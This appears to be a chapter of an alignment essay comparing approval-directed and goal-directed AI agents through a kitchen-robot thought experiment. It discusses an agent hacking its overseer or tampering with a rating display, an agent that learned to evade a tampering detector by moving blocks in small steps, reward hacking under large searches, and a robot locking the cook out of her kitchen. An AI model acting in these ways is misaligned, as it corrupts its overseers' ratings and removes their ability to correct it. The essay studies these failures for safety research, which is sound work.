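The same lever press can be goal-directed or habitual. In some experiments Bouton reviews, rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing, and many tones ended without a pellet. Their pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, though other procedures can produce a habit after about 360. When Bouton and colleagues made every tone bring at least one pellet, pressing became a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing when the reward is predictable. Habits can also become goal-directed again, for instance when the animal is moved to a different place.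 The test therefore classifies a particular action at a particular time rather than the animal as a whole.

Researchers still rely on outcome devaluation tests. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), the experimenters made a reward less attractive by letting mice fill up on it for 45 minutes, instead of making them sick. Mice with limited training then pressed the lever less than they did after filling up on a different flavour.

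We can apply the test to the cheese robot by letting the cheese go bad. The cheese stays where it is, and going right still gets it 70% of the time, but nobody would want it. The robot gets no new ratings before the test. As with the rats, this changes what the result is worth but not the link between action and result. There are two versions because it matters who knows that the cheese is bad. In one, the overseer knows and the robot is aware of this. In the other, only the robot knows. The table includes an approval-directed robot that predicts ratings by a learned shortcut, like the robot that soaked the lentils.

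| Robot | The overseer knows | Only the robot knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome-directed, with the overseer's preferences | Stops fetching | Stops fetching |
| Approval-directed, with a model of outcomes | Stops fetching | Keeps fetching |
| Approval-directed, with a shortcut | Keeps fetching | Keeps fetching |

When the overseer knows the cheese is bad, the shortcut behaves differently from the other two designs, because it can't connect the bad cheese with a lower rating until it has received one. When only the robot knows, the outcome-directed robot behaves differently from both approval-directed ones.

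An experimenter who ran only that second version could easily misread the result. In a rat, persistent pressing for a pellet it would refuse suggests that the rat isn't thinking of the pellet. The approval-directed robot with a model of outcomes also persists, but it may have a detailed forecast of the bad cheese and of the overseer's face on seeing it. It persists because the overseer, as things stand, would rate the trip highly. (An overseer who had asked to hear about such things in advance would rate telling them higher still.)

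Byrnes's Alex passes a similar test. Byrnes said some people act on their self-image even when they are sure nobody will ever find out, or when the people they care about most will despise them for it. Since they stay honest even when honesty brings no approval, they aren't being honest as a means to future approval. As with the robot, this doesn't mean they act without thinking.

### An overseer who knows everything the agent knows

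Moving the cheese and spoiling it separate the robots only if the robot knows something the overseer doesn't. If the overseer learns every relevant fact as soon as the robot does, and still rates actions purely by their expected consequences, then moving the cheese also changes the overseer's beliefs, so the robots always go the same way. Spoiling the cheese doesn't separate them either, because the overseer also knows it is spoiled. The test still identifies a robot that uses a shortcut.

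The diagram for foresight approval is the same however much the overseer knows. The overseer still gives the rating before the robot reaches the cheese, so no arrow runs from the cheese to the rating, and the path condition still rules out an incentive to control the cheese. But Kenton and colleagues found the path condition unreliable in this kind of case. When the cheese moves to the other side, the informed overseer rates the two directions differently, and the robot changes its policy. The robot's behaviour adapts to how its actions affect the cheese through the overseer's judgment, just as the recommender's behaviour adapted to its effect on users through the click records. Kenton and colleagues treat such adaptation as a sign of goal-directed influence, so by their test a robot with a fully informed overseer is steering towards the cheese, and step (4) is true of it.

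One might answer that the overseer directs the robot's behavior toward a goal. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat keeps operating as before, so it isn't an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Likewise, the robot and its overseer together pursue cheese, although the robot would not adapt if the overseer stopped paying attention.

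This answer works for a real overseer who actually judges the actions. It works less well for Christiano's Hugh, because the Hugh with hours to think exists only in Arthur's predictions. When the cheese moves, Arthur predicts that the imagined Hugh would discover it and changes course, without anyone else having to notice. The part of the system that adapts to the world is then inside the agent, as if the thermostat contained its own designer. The more knowledge designers give the imagined overseer, the more accurately step (4) describes the agent.

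Any remaining difference between the two robots comes from what the overseer cares about besides consequences. If the overseer objects to lying to a shopkeeper to get the cheese, the robots can still act differently, however well informed the overseer is.

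## Does making the forecast itself involve choosing?

In the cheese example, the robots have their forecasts ready before they pick a direction. A real predictor has limited time and computing power, so it has to choose which calculations to do. Its forecast may also change the rating it is trying to predict. In either case, the agent might be choosing based on consequences before it compares any actions.

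### Predicting two weeks of thought

Jessica Taylor claimed in her 2016 notes that predicting a planner requires consequentialist machinery. In the discussion that followed, another researcher asked why planners should be special, since people expect to build machines that predict many kinds of system without first understanding each kind.

Taylor replied with an argument she credited to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Anyone who expects a machine to predict someone who plans should be able to explain how. The machine could simulate the person physically, but that would take far too much computing. More plausibly, it would infer what the person is aiming for and use its own planning ability to work out what they would do. People would then need to understand how the machine plans to trust its predictions.

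The other researcher thought that a rough model of a person, much simpler than a model of their whole brain, could predict most of what they do. A machine can learn to predict the weather without built-in weather faculties, and by the same reasoning it could learn to predict planners without built-in planning faculties.

Taylor then described how people work through hard questions by using quick pattern recognition to decide what to think about first, then applying it to each result until they have an answer. If someone breaks a hard mathematical question into parts, a system that predicts the answer may have to do the same. If it picks unhelpful parts, it wastes computation and predicts badly unless it has an enormous amount of hardware. Taylor thought this was clear when predicting a person who thinks for two weeks, but less clear for one who thinks for a minute, where pattern recognition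 alone might be enough.

The kitchen robot can face this problem on a small scale. The cook is planning a large lunch and will take two weeks to rate the robot's proposal to serve crab. She will rate it 9 if the harbour market is open that day and 1 if it is closed. The robot gives each a 50% chance, so it predicts 5, which will be off by 4 either way. It has time for only one calculation, and it works out the market's holidays because that would remove the whole error, while working out the exact price of crab would change the prediction by 0.2 at most.

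The robot has now chosen by consequences: it predicted how each of two calculations would affect its forecasting error and picked the better one. But it was pursuing an accurate forecast of the cook's rating, not a good lunch, and the calculations affect nothing except that forecast. The choice would be more worrying if the options included phoning the cook, because a call can make her rating easier to predict by changing her mind.

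Taylor accepted that weather forecasting might also involve some choice of this kind, such as deciding to simulate the clouds over an important region in detail. She thought a simple method would be enough for that, in which a neural network picks the simulations and training reinforces the choices that make the forecast more accurate. She didn't expect such a simple method to predict a person doing new research for more than an hour.

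The other researcher pointed out that this was a different argument. Taylor had first said that predicting a planner takes planning, and was now saying that predicting anything takes some setting of priorities. The second claim covers far more systems but is less alarming, since few people worry about a weather program because it sets priorities.

By the end they agreed that a network could learn to plan without anyone understanding how. Researchers have since found such plans inside networks that play games. Taylor still worried about safety. She thought a very accurate predictor would be safe but a fairly accurate one might not be. In her most extreme case, the network contains an agent with its own aims, and the agent predicts correctly until a wrong prediction would serve those aims. IssaRice quotes a related concern that people simulated in enough detail inside a predictor might try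 to break out of it. Taylor said she wasn't completely convinced by the argument she was defending.

In the same exchange, Christiano mostly agreed with the argument. He expected that designers could not directly train a simple model to do everything people can do, but might train one to control computing machinery that does. He expected the model's behaviour would then be "consequentialist" in the sense of being optimized for a result. He rejected the conclusion that researchers must first settle the theory of good decisions, because an agent that defers to people can use a poor theory for a while and let them correct it.

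A similar disagreement appears in the discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter objected that its examples all assume an advanced agent locked in a box and told to make its predictions match reality, while real predictors are models that designers fit to past observations and then apply to new ones. The reply was that the model that fits best may well be a consequentialist, because consequentialist reasoning works in more situations than rules of thumb do.

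Both points can be right. Past observations are fixed, so a model can't fit them better by influencing the world, and fitting doesn't directly reward influence. But fitting doesn't rule out a model that plans, if planning helps it match the data. The crab robot plans its calculations, but influencing the cook wouldn't help it. It is harder to say how a fitted model would use its planning ability in new situations, and Taylor's concern about partly accurate predictors applies there.

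### Letting Hugh approve the calculations

Christiano had considered this problem in his 2014 essay. Arthur might make a calculation because he believes it will help him predict Hugh's ratings, and he would then be pursuing a goal internally even though he appears approval-directed from outside. Christiano proposed making the internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur would make a calculation because Hugh would rate that decision highly. In the kitchen example, the robot would check the market's holidays because the cook would approve of checking them.

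He thought the result might even be better than maximizing Hugh's approval. Suppose the cook overrates any dish with a French name. A robot that searches for the proposal with the highest rating may discover this and start naming everything in French. A robot that needs her approval for each step of its thinking would not look for her weaknesses, because she wouldn't approve of the search.

One reader of the essay couldn't see how this avoids errors in Hugh's ratings instead of moving them down a level. If the cook can misjudge a menu, she can also misjudge a line of thought. The reply was partly that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever process generates the options, with the concession that even with a dumb process, a long enough search will eventually find options he misjudges. Internal approval helps to the extent that it prevents the long search, and that depends on Hugh recognizing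 the search as a search for his mistakes.

The remedy could also lead to an infinite regress. To decide whether to check the holidays, the robot has to predict how the cook would rate checking them. That prediction takes calculations, and the robot would have to predict her rating of each of those too. Christiano gave the example of one of a computer's most basic operations, moving data from one register (a small storage location in the processor) to another. Deciding whether Hugh would approve of the move would itself involve moving data between registers.

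He answered that approval direction stops applying at some level, as goal direction does. A chess program moves a number between registers because that is the next instruction, without evaluating whether this will help it win. A programmer wrote the instruction for that purpose. An agent can likewise follow a rule of thumb without thinking about why it has it. An approval-directed agent could also run on fixed instructions and habits, provided that whoever or whatever chose them was aiming for behaviour that Hugh approves of.

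This stops the regress, but how the lowest level came about then matters a great deal. If a programmer wrote it, the cook can at least ask the programmer about it. If training produced it by rewarding accurate predictions, the robot has its habits of thought because they led to accuracy, whether or not the cook would have approved of them. In 2014 Christiano doubted that a search that judges candidate agents only by their behaviour could produce an approval-directed one. He later came to think it probably could.

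Two other difficulties are practical. First, internal approval may be harder to learn than internal goals, because data showing that one thing leads to another is much more plentiful than data showing that a user approves of something. Second, approved steps may not add up to approved behaviour. Christiano wrote that they should if Hugh is coherent, just as steps that each maximize some quantity lead to behaviour that maximizes it. But he told a commenter that his largest concern was whether approval-directed behaviour would emerge from approval-directed parts, since this might be more brittle than building a goal-directed agent out of goal-directed parts. An agent built this way can also make decisions too subtle for Hugh to follow, which Christiano counted as an advantage but which is a disadvantage for a designer who wants Hugh to understand what he is approving.

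### Forecasts that come true because someone made them

So far, the cook has not seen the robot's forecast. Now suppose she sees it before rating a proposal, and approves the proposal if the forecast gives at least a 0.5 chance that she will, and rejects it otherwise.

The cook approves the proposal if the robot forecasts 1 and rejects it if the robot forecasts 0, so both forecasts are perfectly accurate and the robot can't use accuracy to choose between them. A robot that corrects its errors will move from 0.7 up to 1, because a forecast of 0.7 leads to approval, and from 0.3 down to 0, because a forecast of 0.3 leads to rejection. The cook has no opinion of crab for the robot to discover, so whether she ends up approving of it depends on the forecast the robot happened to start with.

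A contrary cook causes the opposite problem. She approves if the robot shows her a forecast below 0.5 and disapproves otherwise, so no forecast it shows her can be accurate.

Perdomo and colleagues (2020) named this kind of problem performative prediction and developed a general theory of it. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, therefore charges a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely. They distinguish stable forecasts from optimal ones. A stable forecast is the best one for the data that result from using it, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. An optimal forecast has the lowest error when each possible forecast is judged on the data it would itself produce.

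Suppose a less suggestible cook approves with probability 0.2 + 0.6*p*, where *p* is the forecast she sees. If the robot starts at 0.9, she approves 74% of the time. The robot retrains and forecasts 0.74, and she then approves 64.4% of the time. After a few more rounds the forecast settles near 0.5, which is stable because at 0.5 she approves half the time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable forecast if the forecast affects the data weakly enough. Here that means her chance of approving must change by less than the forecast does, and it changes by 0.6 times as much. The guarantee doesn't cover the easily led cook, because she jumps from rejection to approval at 0.5.

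The robot is scored by its squared error, with approval counted as 1 and rejection as 0. The stable forecast of 0.5 has an error of 0.25 every time. If the robot forecasts 1, the cook approves 80% of the time, and the average error is 0.2 × 1² = 0.20. A forecast of 0 does equally well. So a robot that takes its influence into account makes an extreme forecast because that makes the cook more predictable, even though it can calculate that the forecast is wrong.

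Oesterheld, Treutlein, Cooper and Hudson showed in 2023 that this is a general problem. Under scoring rules that normally reward honesty, the forecast with the best expected score usually differs from what the predictor believes will happen once it has made the forecast. They found rules for questions with two possible answers that bring the best forecast as close as one likes to a self-confirming one, as long as the predictor's influence is limited. No rules can do this for questions with more than two possible answers, such as how a cook will rate an action in whole numbers from 0 to 10.

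Their result concerns predictors that choose a forecast for its score. *Predictors as Agents*, an essay on the same problem, considers which of several self-confirming forecasts a predictor would pick. In its example, Alice and Bob are on uncertain terms. If an AI system predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, Bob may spread rumours about her and so provoke her into doing it. If the system predicts that Alice will support him, Bob may try to make peace, which leads her to support him. According to the essay, the system will favour whichever outcome is easier to predict. In the extreme case, a far more capable predictor might find a speech that makes people who hear it repeat it and then behave very predictably, though the essay acknowledges that no such speech may exist. More generally, the essay argues that a complicated world probably has many self-confirming forecasts, and that a predictor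 that searches them for the most predictable outcome is steering the world.

Whether a predictor steers in this way depends on how it is trained. Retraining on old records moved the forecast to 0.5 and did not tend to make the cook more predictable. Only the robot that compared forecasts by their expected error, including the effect of the cook's reaction, went to the extremes. So prediction does not require choosing forecasts by their consequences, but rewarding a predictor for accuracy after people have acted on its forecasts encourages it.

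### Could Arthur's forecast of his own behaviour come true?

Hiding the forecast from the overseer would solve the cook's problem but not all of Arthur's, because Arthur acts on his forecasts and his actions can change Hugh.

One commenter on Christiano's essay disputed the claim that Arthur will make no effort to manipulate later ratings. The commenter thought an Arthur who learns from examples is much like AIXI with a horizon of one step, an agent that maximizes only its next reward. Such an agent would still take over the device Hugh uses to enter ratings if it could do so in a single action. With one action, Arthur might cut the device's connection, which would give him as long as he liked to get control of it, or show Hugh an argument that gives Hugh an alien set of values and a very high opinion of Arthur.

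Christiano replied that AIXI and Arthur compare different numbers. Suppose Arthur can either do nothing or hack Hugh's mind, and that the ratings are as follows:

| Action | Rating from Hugh as he is | Rating from Hugh after the hack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hack | 0.1 | 1 |

One-step AIXI compares the rating it would receive after doing nothing, 0.8, with the rating it would receive after the hack, 1. It hacks. Arthur instead asks how Hugh will rate each action, given how likely it is that somebody will have hacked Hugh by then. If Arthur puts that chance at *q*, his predictions are

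do nothing: 0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q* = 0.8 − 0.6*q*

hack: 0.1(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 0.1 + 0.9*q*

The two are equal when *q* is about 0.47. Below that Arthur does nothing, and above it he hacks.

But *q* is largely a prediction of what Arthur himself will do. If he is sure he will hack Hugh, hacking looks better and he does it, and the same holds for doing nothing. Either prediction would therefore come true, as the forecasts of 0 and 1 did for the easily led cook. Christiano said it was hard to know what would happen, and that lower-level parts of the agent would have to determine the outcome. He still thought this was a different kind of problem from AIXI's, since AIXI hacks regardless of what it expects itself to do.

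It is odd for an agent to hack because it expects to. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), an essay on whether people can assign probabilities to their own choices, discusses the philosopher James Joyce's reply to a related worry. Joyce holds that it is always fallacious to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this." He thinks agents can have probabilities for their own acts without harm, as long as the probability of an act is not used to calculate the expected utility of any act. Arthur's rule breaks this condition because *q* appears in the predicted ratings of both actions.

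One of the protections Christiano offered removes *q*. If approval means the rating Hugh would give an action in a world where Arthur doesn't take it, the hack can't affect its own rating. Doing nothing then gets 0.8 and hacking gets 0.1, whatever Arthur expects himself to do. But this definition isn't enough for an agent that learns from examples, because if Hugh enters his ratings after a hack, the agent learns from those ratings. The other protection is to limit the agent to a small set of actions, each too minor to contain a whole plan for seizing control.

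Christiano thought the main remaining danger came from outsiders. Someone who displaced Hugh could enter high ratings for the actions that had helped displace him, and if Arthur foresaw those ratings, he might take those actions. Allowing ratings to be entered long afterwards makes this easier, because a later usurper, or a later Arthur, could then approve of what Arthur does today. In a high-stakes setting, Christiano wouldn't have used the version that learns from examples.

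### Rating one action while taking another

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues turned the idea behind Christiano's protection into a training method called decoupled approval. It would be safest for the agent to describe each action to a person and wait for a rating before acting, so that no action could corrupt its own rating, but this is too slow for most purposes. Decoupled approval gets a similar result without the wait. In each situation, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one and gets a rating for the other, which is called the query.

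Suppose the kitchen robot can either cook or bump the scoreboard that displays the cook's ratings. She rates cooking at 1 and bumping the scoreboard at 0, but a bump adds 10 to the next rating that appears. At the start of training, the robot does each half the time.

| Action rated | True rating | Average displayed if the robot took that action | Average displayed if the robot drew its action separately |
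| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cook | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Jog the scoreboard | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In ordinary training, jogging the scoreboard looks better than cooking by 9. With separate draws, the extra 10 appears half the time whichever action the cook is rating, so it adds an average of 5 to both. Cooking then rates higher by 1, which is the true difference.

The proof is short. Let *k* be the query and δ(*s*, *k*) its true approval. Tampering adds an amount *c* that depends on the situation the agent's own action leads to. One version of the method uses a policy gradient, which changes the agent's settings θ so as to make well-rated actions more probable. Its average update is proportional to

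E[(δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*) ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)] = E[δ(*s*, *k*) ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)] + E[*c*] · E[∇ log π(*k* | *s*)]

where π(*k* | *s*) is the policy's probability of drawing *k*, and ∇ stands for the rate of change as θ changes. The second term splits into a product because the agent draws the two actions independently. Its last factor is zero. The average of ∇ log π(*k* | *s*) equals the rate of change of the sum of all the probabilities, and that sum is always 1. The first term is what the agent would learn from if nobody had tampered with anything. A second version, which learns a score for each action, needs a correction because the agent queries some actions more often than others.

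The proof makes two large assumptions. The first is that tampering changes the rating of every query by the same amount. Christiano's action X does this by raising all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2, but the hack raises one rating by 0.9 and lowers the other by 0.6. An agent that hacked Hugh often enough would learn from a Hugh who likes being hacked, even with separate draws. The assumption also fails for a scoreboard stuck at 10, from which nobody can learn anything. The second assumption is that the overseer knows the environment well enough for the most approved action to be the best one in the long run.

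Uesato and colleagues ran their experiments in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks on the floor encodes the agent's score, so an agent can change its score by pushing a block. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor, and collecting the large apple ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded score ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

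| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, learned scores | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, learned scores | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
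| Trained on true rewards that it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% roughly measures how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The better decoupled agent matched that rate. But most of the improvement came from learning myopically from approval. Agents trained on approval of the action they took didn't seek out the blocks, but threw one if they came across it while gathering apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

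The detector had caught an earlier agent in nearly every episode, but the agent that trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The decoupled agents needed no detector, and their overseer did not try to penalize tampering.

Each result is an average over two training runs, whose tampering rates usually differed by less than three percentage points. A bigger limitation is that the overseer was a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so its approval was almost ideal. The agent could change the recorded ratings by pushing blocks around, but it couldn't persuade the overseer of anything. The experiment therefore tested the case the proof covers. It shows that the method works with large neural networks, but not what happens when an agent can change an overseer's mind.

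MONA, a later method from the same company, keeps the myopic training and the far-sighted approval, but its overseer rates the action the agent takes. This leaves in place the incentive that separate draws were meant to remove. A designer could combine MONA with separate draws, but the overseer would then have to rate actions that nobody takes. Neither method would protect an overseer whom the agent can persuade to prefer the wrong action.

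## What happens if the predictor learns the overseer's goals instead of the overseer's judgment?

An approval predictor can learn the wrong thing even from honest ratings. In *Learn policies or goals?* on Arbital, Christiano accepted that a good predictor might infer the overseer's goals and predict approval for whatever advances them. Such a predictor relies on a guess about a person's goals, and Christiano hoped approval direction would make wrong guesses of that kind less dangerous.

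### Why a predictor would learn goals

Some researchers thought machines should learn people's goals directly, for instance by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from someone's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. They argued that the simplest description of how someone acts is often a goal plus a model of the world, and pointed out that ratings of individual decisions take a lot of work to collect. Christiano replied to both points that an approval-directed agent can also infer goals and use them to predict ratings.

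Suppose the kitchen robot has 50 ingredients and 10 ways to prepare each. Learning the cook's rating for each combination separately would take 500 ratings. But if the combinations lead to only six kinds of dinner, the robot can learn from cookbooks which kind each combination leads to, and learn how much the cook likes each kind by watching what she makes for herself. It then needs only a few ratings to confirm that she rates a combination by the dinner it leads to.

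Christiano thought a good predictor could probably do without even those few. Giving a rating is itself an action, so a predictor that has learned that people act to get what they want can guess that they will also approve of actions that get them what they want.

There is some evidence for this saving. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of which required picking the one correct reply out of four. The best reward model scored 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, scored 79.5%. It had learned to judge replies mostly from sources other than human ratings, though developers also use human ratings to train general models.

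### A goal that the agent can overrule

An approval-directed agent uses the inferred goal as only one piece of evidence about the rating an action would get. Christiano wrote that such an agent treats goal inference as "a means to an end". The agent can recognize that the inferred goal is an approximation and depart from it when it predicts that the users would object to the results.

In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano gave the example of a user who tells an approval-directed agent to paint all the cars pink. The agent takes this as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The user's approval depends partly on how well a step gets the cars painted, but the user would reject a plan with huge side effects, and Christiano wanted the agent to learn that too.

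Christiano also favored the indirect approach because a capable agent could use it to improve the method for inferring goals. Researchers who design such a method need a standard for comparing methods, and approval direction makes that standard explicit, since a method is good if it leads to actions with high approval. Christiano thought this help would be needed because inverse reinforcement learning has to treat a person's decisions as partly rational and partly mistaken, and then keep only the rational part. In an essay on this problem, he pointed out that inverse reinforcement learning gives no guidance on how to separate the two.

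### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky doubted that the agent would overrule its inferred goal when it mattered. In Christiano's account of the objection, the predictor learns that people take and approve of whichever action maximizes expected utility. It applies this rule using its own version of their values, starting beliefs and way of making decisions, none of which exactly matches the real ones. It might then kill its users, or do something else irreversible, because that action has the highest expected utility according to what it has learned.

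The kitchen robot can make a milder mistake of the same kind. Suppose the cook always puts too much salt in the beans, and dinner would be worth 12 instead of 10 without the extra salt. The robot could keep her from adding it by soaking the beans and then locking her out of the kitchen until dinner is ready. A predictor that rates actions by the dinners they lead to would favor this plan. A predictor of what the cook would say if she considered the plan would probably predict that she would object, because its evidence includes her telling a friend that she would never forgive anyone who shut her out of her own kitchen.

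| Action | Goal-based prediction | Judgment-based prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the beans in the packet | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Soak the beans | 8 | 8 |
| Soak the beans and lock the cook out | −1 + 0.9 × 12 = 9.8 | 0 |

The two predictors make the same prediction for every action the cook has rated, so no test on her past ratings can tell them apart. Their predictions differ only for locking her out, and a robot that uses the goal-based predictor will lock her out the first time it considers doing so.

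### Would this be a bad prediction?

Any person would see that this is a bad prediction of a human, so Christiano thought the question was how hard it would be for a machine to recognize that too. He expected it to be fairly easy, because people talk about their decisions. They have discussed this kind of error, and have said that they wouldn't endorse an irreversible and possibly catastrophic action without being consulted. To use this evidence, a predictor only has to learn that someone who calls an action a catastrophic mistake won't take it. Christiano thought that was much easier than modelling a person as someone who pursues goals roughly rationally, since such a model would also have to explain what the person says. To predict that people would approve of their own deaths, a predictor would also have to predict how they would explain their approval, without detecting that real people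 never give such explanations.

He also argued that the wrong theory would fail on ordinary evidence. He wrote that expected utility maximization, taken literally, can hardly reproduce "even a single human decision". The cook has salted her own beans for years, but a person who cared only about the dinner would have handed the salt to someone else long ago. A predictor that took this into account would have evidence against its theory before the question of the lock came up.

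This argument depends on the evidence having enough weight in training. If the robot trains only on ratings and rarely gets a chance to lock the cook out, its mistake about the lockout will barely affect its average error, like the mistake about the lentils. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a related result about agents. Training for the highest average score permits a nearly optimal agent that has learned the wrong goal and pursues it when new situations bring it into conflict with the intended one. An agent that comes close to minimizing its worst shortfall in any situation can't have this fault. Yudkowsky similarly wanted Christiano's predictor to be really accurate, not just reasonable given past data.

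Christiano's last reply was that the predictor doesn't have to be right about a strange case the first time, as long as it can detect that it is uncertain, for instance because several hypotheses that fit the past disagree. Whether this is enough depends on what the agent does with its uncertainty. If the robot gives the goal-based prediction probability *p* and the judgment-based prediction the rest, the lockout's expected rating is 9.8*p*, which is more than the 8 for soaking alone when *p* is above about 0.82. A robot that gives the wrong hypothesis a probability of 90% therefore locks the door despite its uncertainty. If the judgment-based prediction were −100, that probability would have to be above 98% for the robot to lock the door. Averaging protects the cook only if the ratings reflect how bad the worst cases are, as they had to for Arthur at the bridge.

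A more cautious robot could act on the lowest prediction it considers plausible, or ask the cook. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies a similar rule, called pessimism, for choosing among a language model's answers, and derives bounds that show its advantage in a simplified mathematical setting. The rule helps only if the right hypothesis is among those the robot considers.

### The crater and the search

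These replies rest on Christiano's view that a person's real preferences are surrounded by "a massive crater" of interpretations that are good enough, because an agent that starts with any of them will let the user correct it. The goal-based robot's interpretation is very close to the right one when measured by error on past ratings, but it is outside the crater because the robot locks out the person who would correct it. So the size of the crater depends on whether nearby interpretations preserve the overseer's ability to object.

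Ryan Carey, another researcher in the discussion, accepted the picture for actions people ordinarily take. He wrote that if an agent chooses among such actions, those similar to good-enough ones may also be good. But an approval-directed agent searches for the action with the highest predicted rating, and Carey expected the search to find extreme actions nobody had foreseen, some of them catastrophic.

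A calculation shows how a search can find errors that rarely show up in ordinary cases. Suppose the robot generates dinner plans, and the cook would like 90% of them and hate 10%. The predicted ratings for the plans she would like follow a bell curve with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. For the plans she would hate, the average is 3, but the standard deviation is 2, because the predictor has seen few plans like them and makes larger errors.

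| Predicted rating | How common such plans are | Share that the cook would hate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any | All plans | 10% |
| Above 8 | 1 in 47 | 3% |
| Above 9 | 1 in 740 | 10% |
| Above 10 | 1 in 19,000 | 45% |
| Above 11 | 1 in 290,000 | 92% |

A robot that considers about fifty plans will usually find one rated above 8, and plans rated that high are safer than plans picked at random. But a robot that considers hundreds of thousands will probably end up with a plan the cook would hate. The predictor is the same in both cases, and it would do well on a test of a few hundred random plans.

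*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) develops this idea for language models that generate many answers and keep the one a reward model scores highest. Generating more answers can keep improving the results, or it can lead to reward hacking, in which the top-scored answer is wrong. When scores follow a bell curve, reward hacking can occur if the scores of wrong answers vary widely, as in the dinner example. The paper also derives a warning sign for when to stop generating answers, calculated from the scores alone. It works best when the scores of right and wrong answers form separate groups.

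Carey mentioned another remedy, called quantilizing, in which the agent picks at random from the better actions in a known range of human actions instead of taking the best one. A robot that picked at random from all the plans rated above 8 would choose one the cook hates about 3% of the time, however many plans it considered. But it would also give up the best plans, and a 3% risk is too high if the plans the cook hates are disasters.

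Yudkowsky expected trouble of this kind from any function a machine learns by standard training. He predicted "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary but get the wrong output, and thought a powerful search would find them. Christiano replied that researchers can run many experiments on systems whose failures aren't catastrophic before they depend on the method. He gave alignment methods a more than one in three chance of scaling up without much extra work, and thought Yudkowsky gave them less than one in ten.

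### Searching a reward model for its favourite answer

Researchers can run the search Carey worried about if the set of possible answers is small enough. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this with ten publicly available reward models that scored well on an earlier version of Malik and colleagues' benchmark. In one test, each model scored more than 7,000 possible answers to a question asking for the greatest thing, person or concept ever. They compared the results with rankings from a website where 12,515 visitors had chosen between pairs of the same items about 1.8 million times.

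Most of the top-rated answers were sensible. The top-rated answer was "Unconditional love" for five models and compassion or imagination for others, but it was "Sports bra" for one model and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another. An agent that acted on either of those two answers would do something odd, although both models had done well on the benchmark. This fits Carey's rejoinder. The results also fit Christiano's crater, since few people would object to most of the models' top answers.

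The rest of the rankings are less reassuring. The average rank correlation between a model and the website's visitors was 0.29, which means they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was weakest among the items that people ranked lowest. The visitors put the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it considerably higher. A predictor that has to keep an agent away from disasters needs to be most reliable when judging the worst items.

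The models agreed with one another more than with people, with an average correlation of 0.55. This matters for Christiano's point about uncertainty, because an agent that relies on disagreement between predictors won't detect an error they share. But some of the gap between the models and people comes from how the human data were collected. The website's visitors chose to take part, saw pictures of the items and answered a slightly different question, so Christian and colleagues didn't expect a close match.

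### The same ratings and different values

Developers usually make a reward model by taking a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text and training it further on people's choices between replies. A later experiment by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested what determines a reward model's scores when those choices don't settle a question. They built reward models from two language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using the same choices and training settings for both.

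The researchers asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had each reward model score every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary as an answer. The reward model built from Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the one built from Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In a separate series, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the gap substantially. Reward models built from a third language model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many.

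The researchers tested ten existing reward models with 54 versions of the question and found the same pattern. On average, the ten top-scored words from a Gemma-based model included five about relationships and none about achievement. For a Llama-based model, the averages were 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement. The original language models had the same leanings before anyone trained them on ratings.

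Christiano hoped this process would reduce the amount of rating data needed, because the predictor would learn most of what it needs from other sources and use the ratings to confirm it. The experiment shows that the predictor also picks up values from those sources that the overseers never expressed, and that tens of thousands of ratings may not remove them. Two robots trained on the same ratings from the same cook could therefore predict different approval for an action she has never rated.

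It doesn't show that either prediction would be dangerous. "Love" and "freedom" are both reasonable answers, and both would be in Christiano's crater. Christian and colleagues measured the scores of single words, so their results don't show how a reward model would rate a plan to disempower its users, or whether it reaches its scores by inferring a goal. Yudkowsky had foreseen a difficulty with any experiment on this dispute. A small system may seem to have learned a concept perfectly only because the test problems resemble the training problems, and the cases that matter most may not come up until it is too late to test them.

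### When the stand-in differs from the overseer

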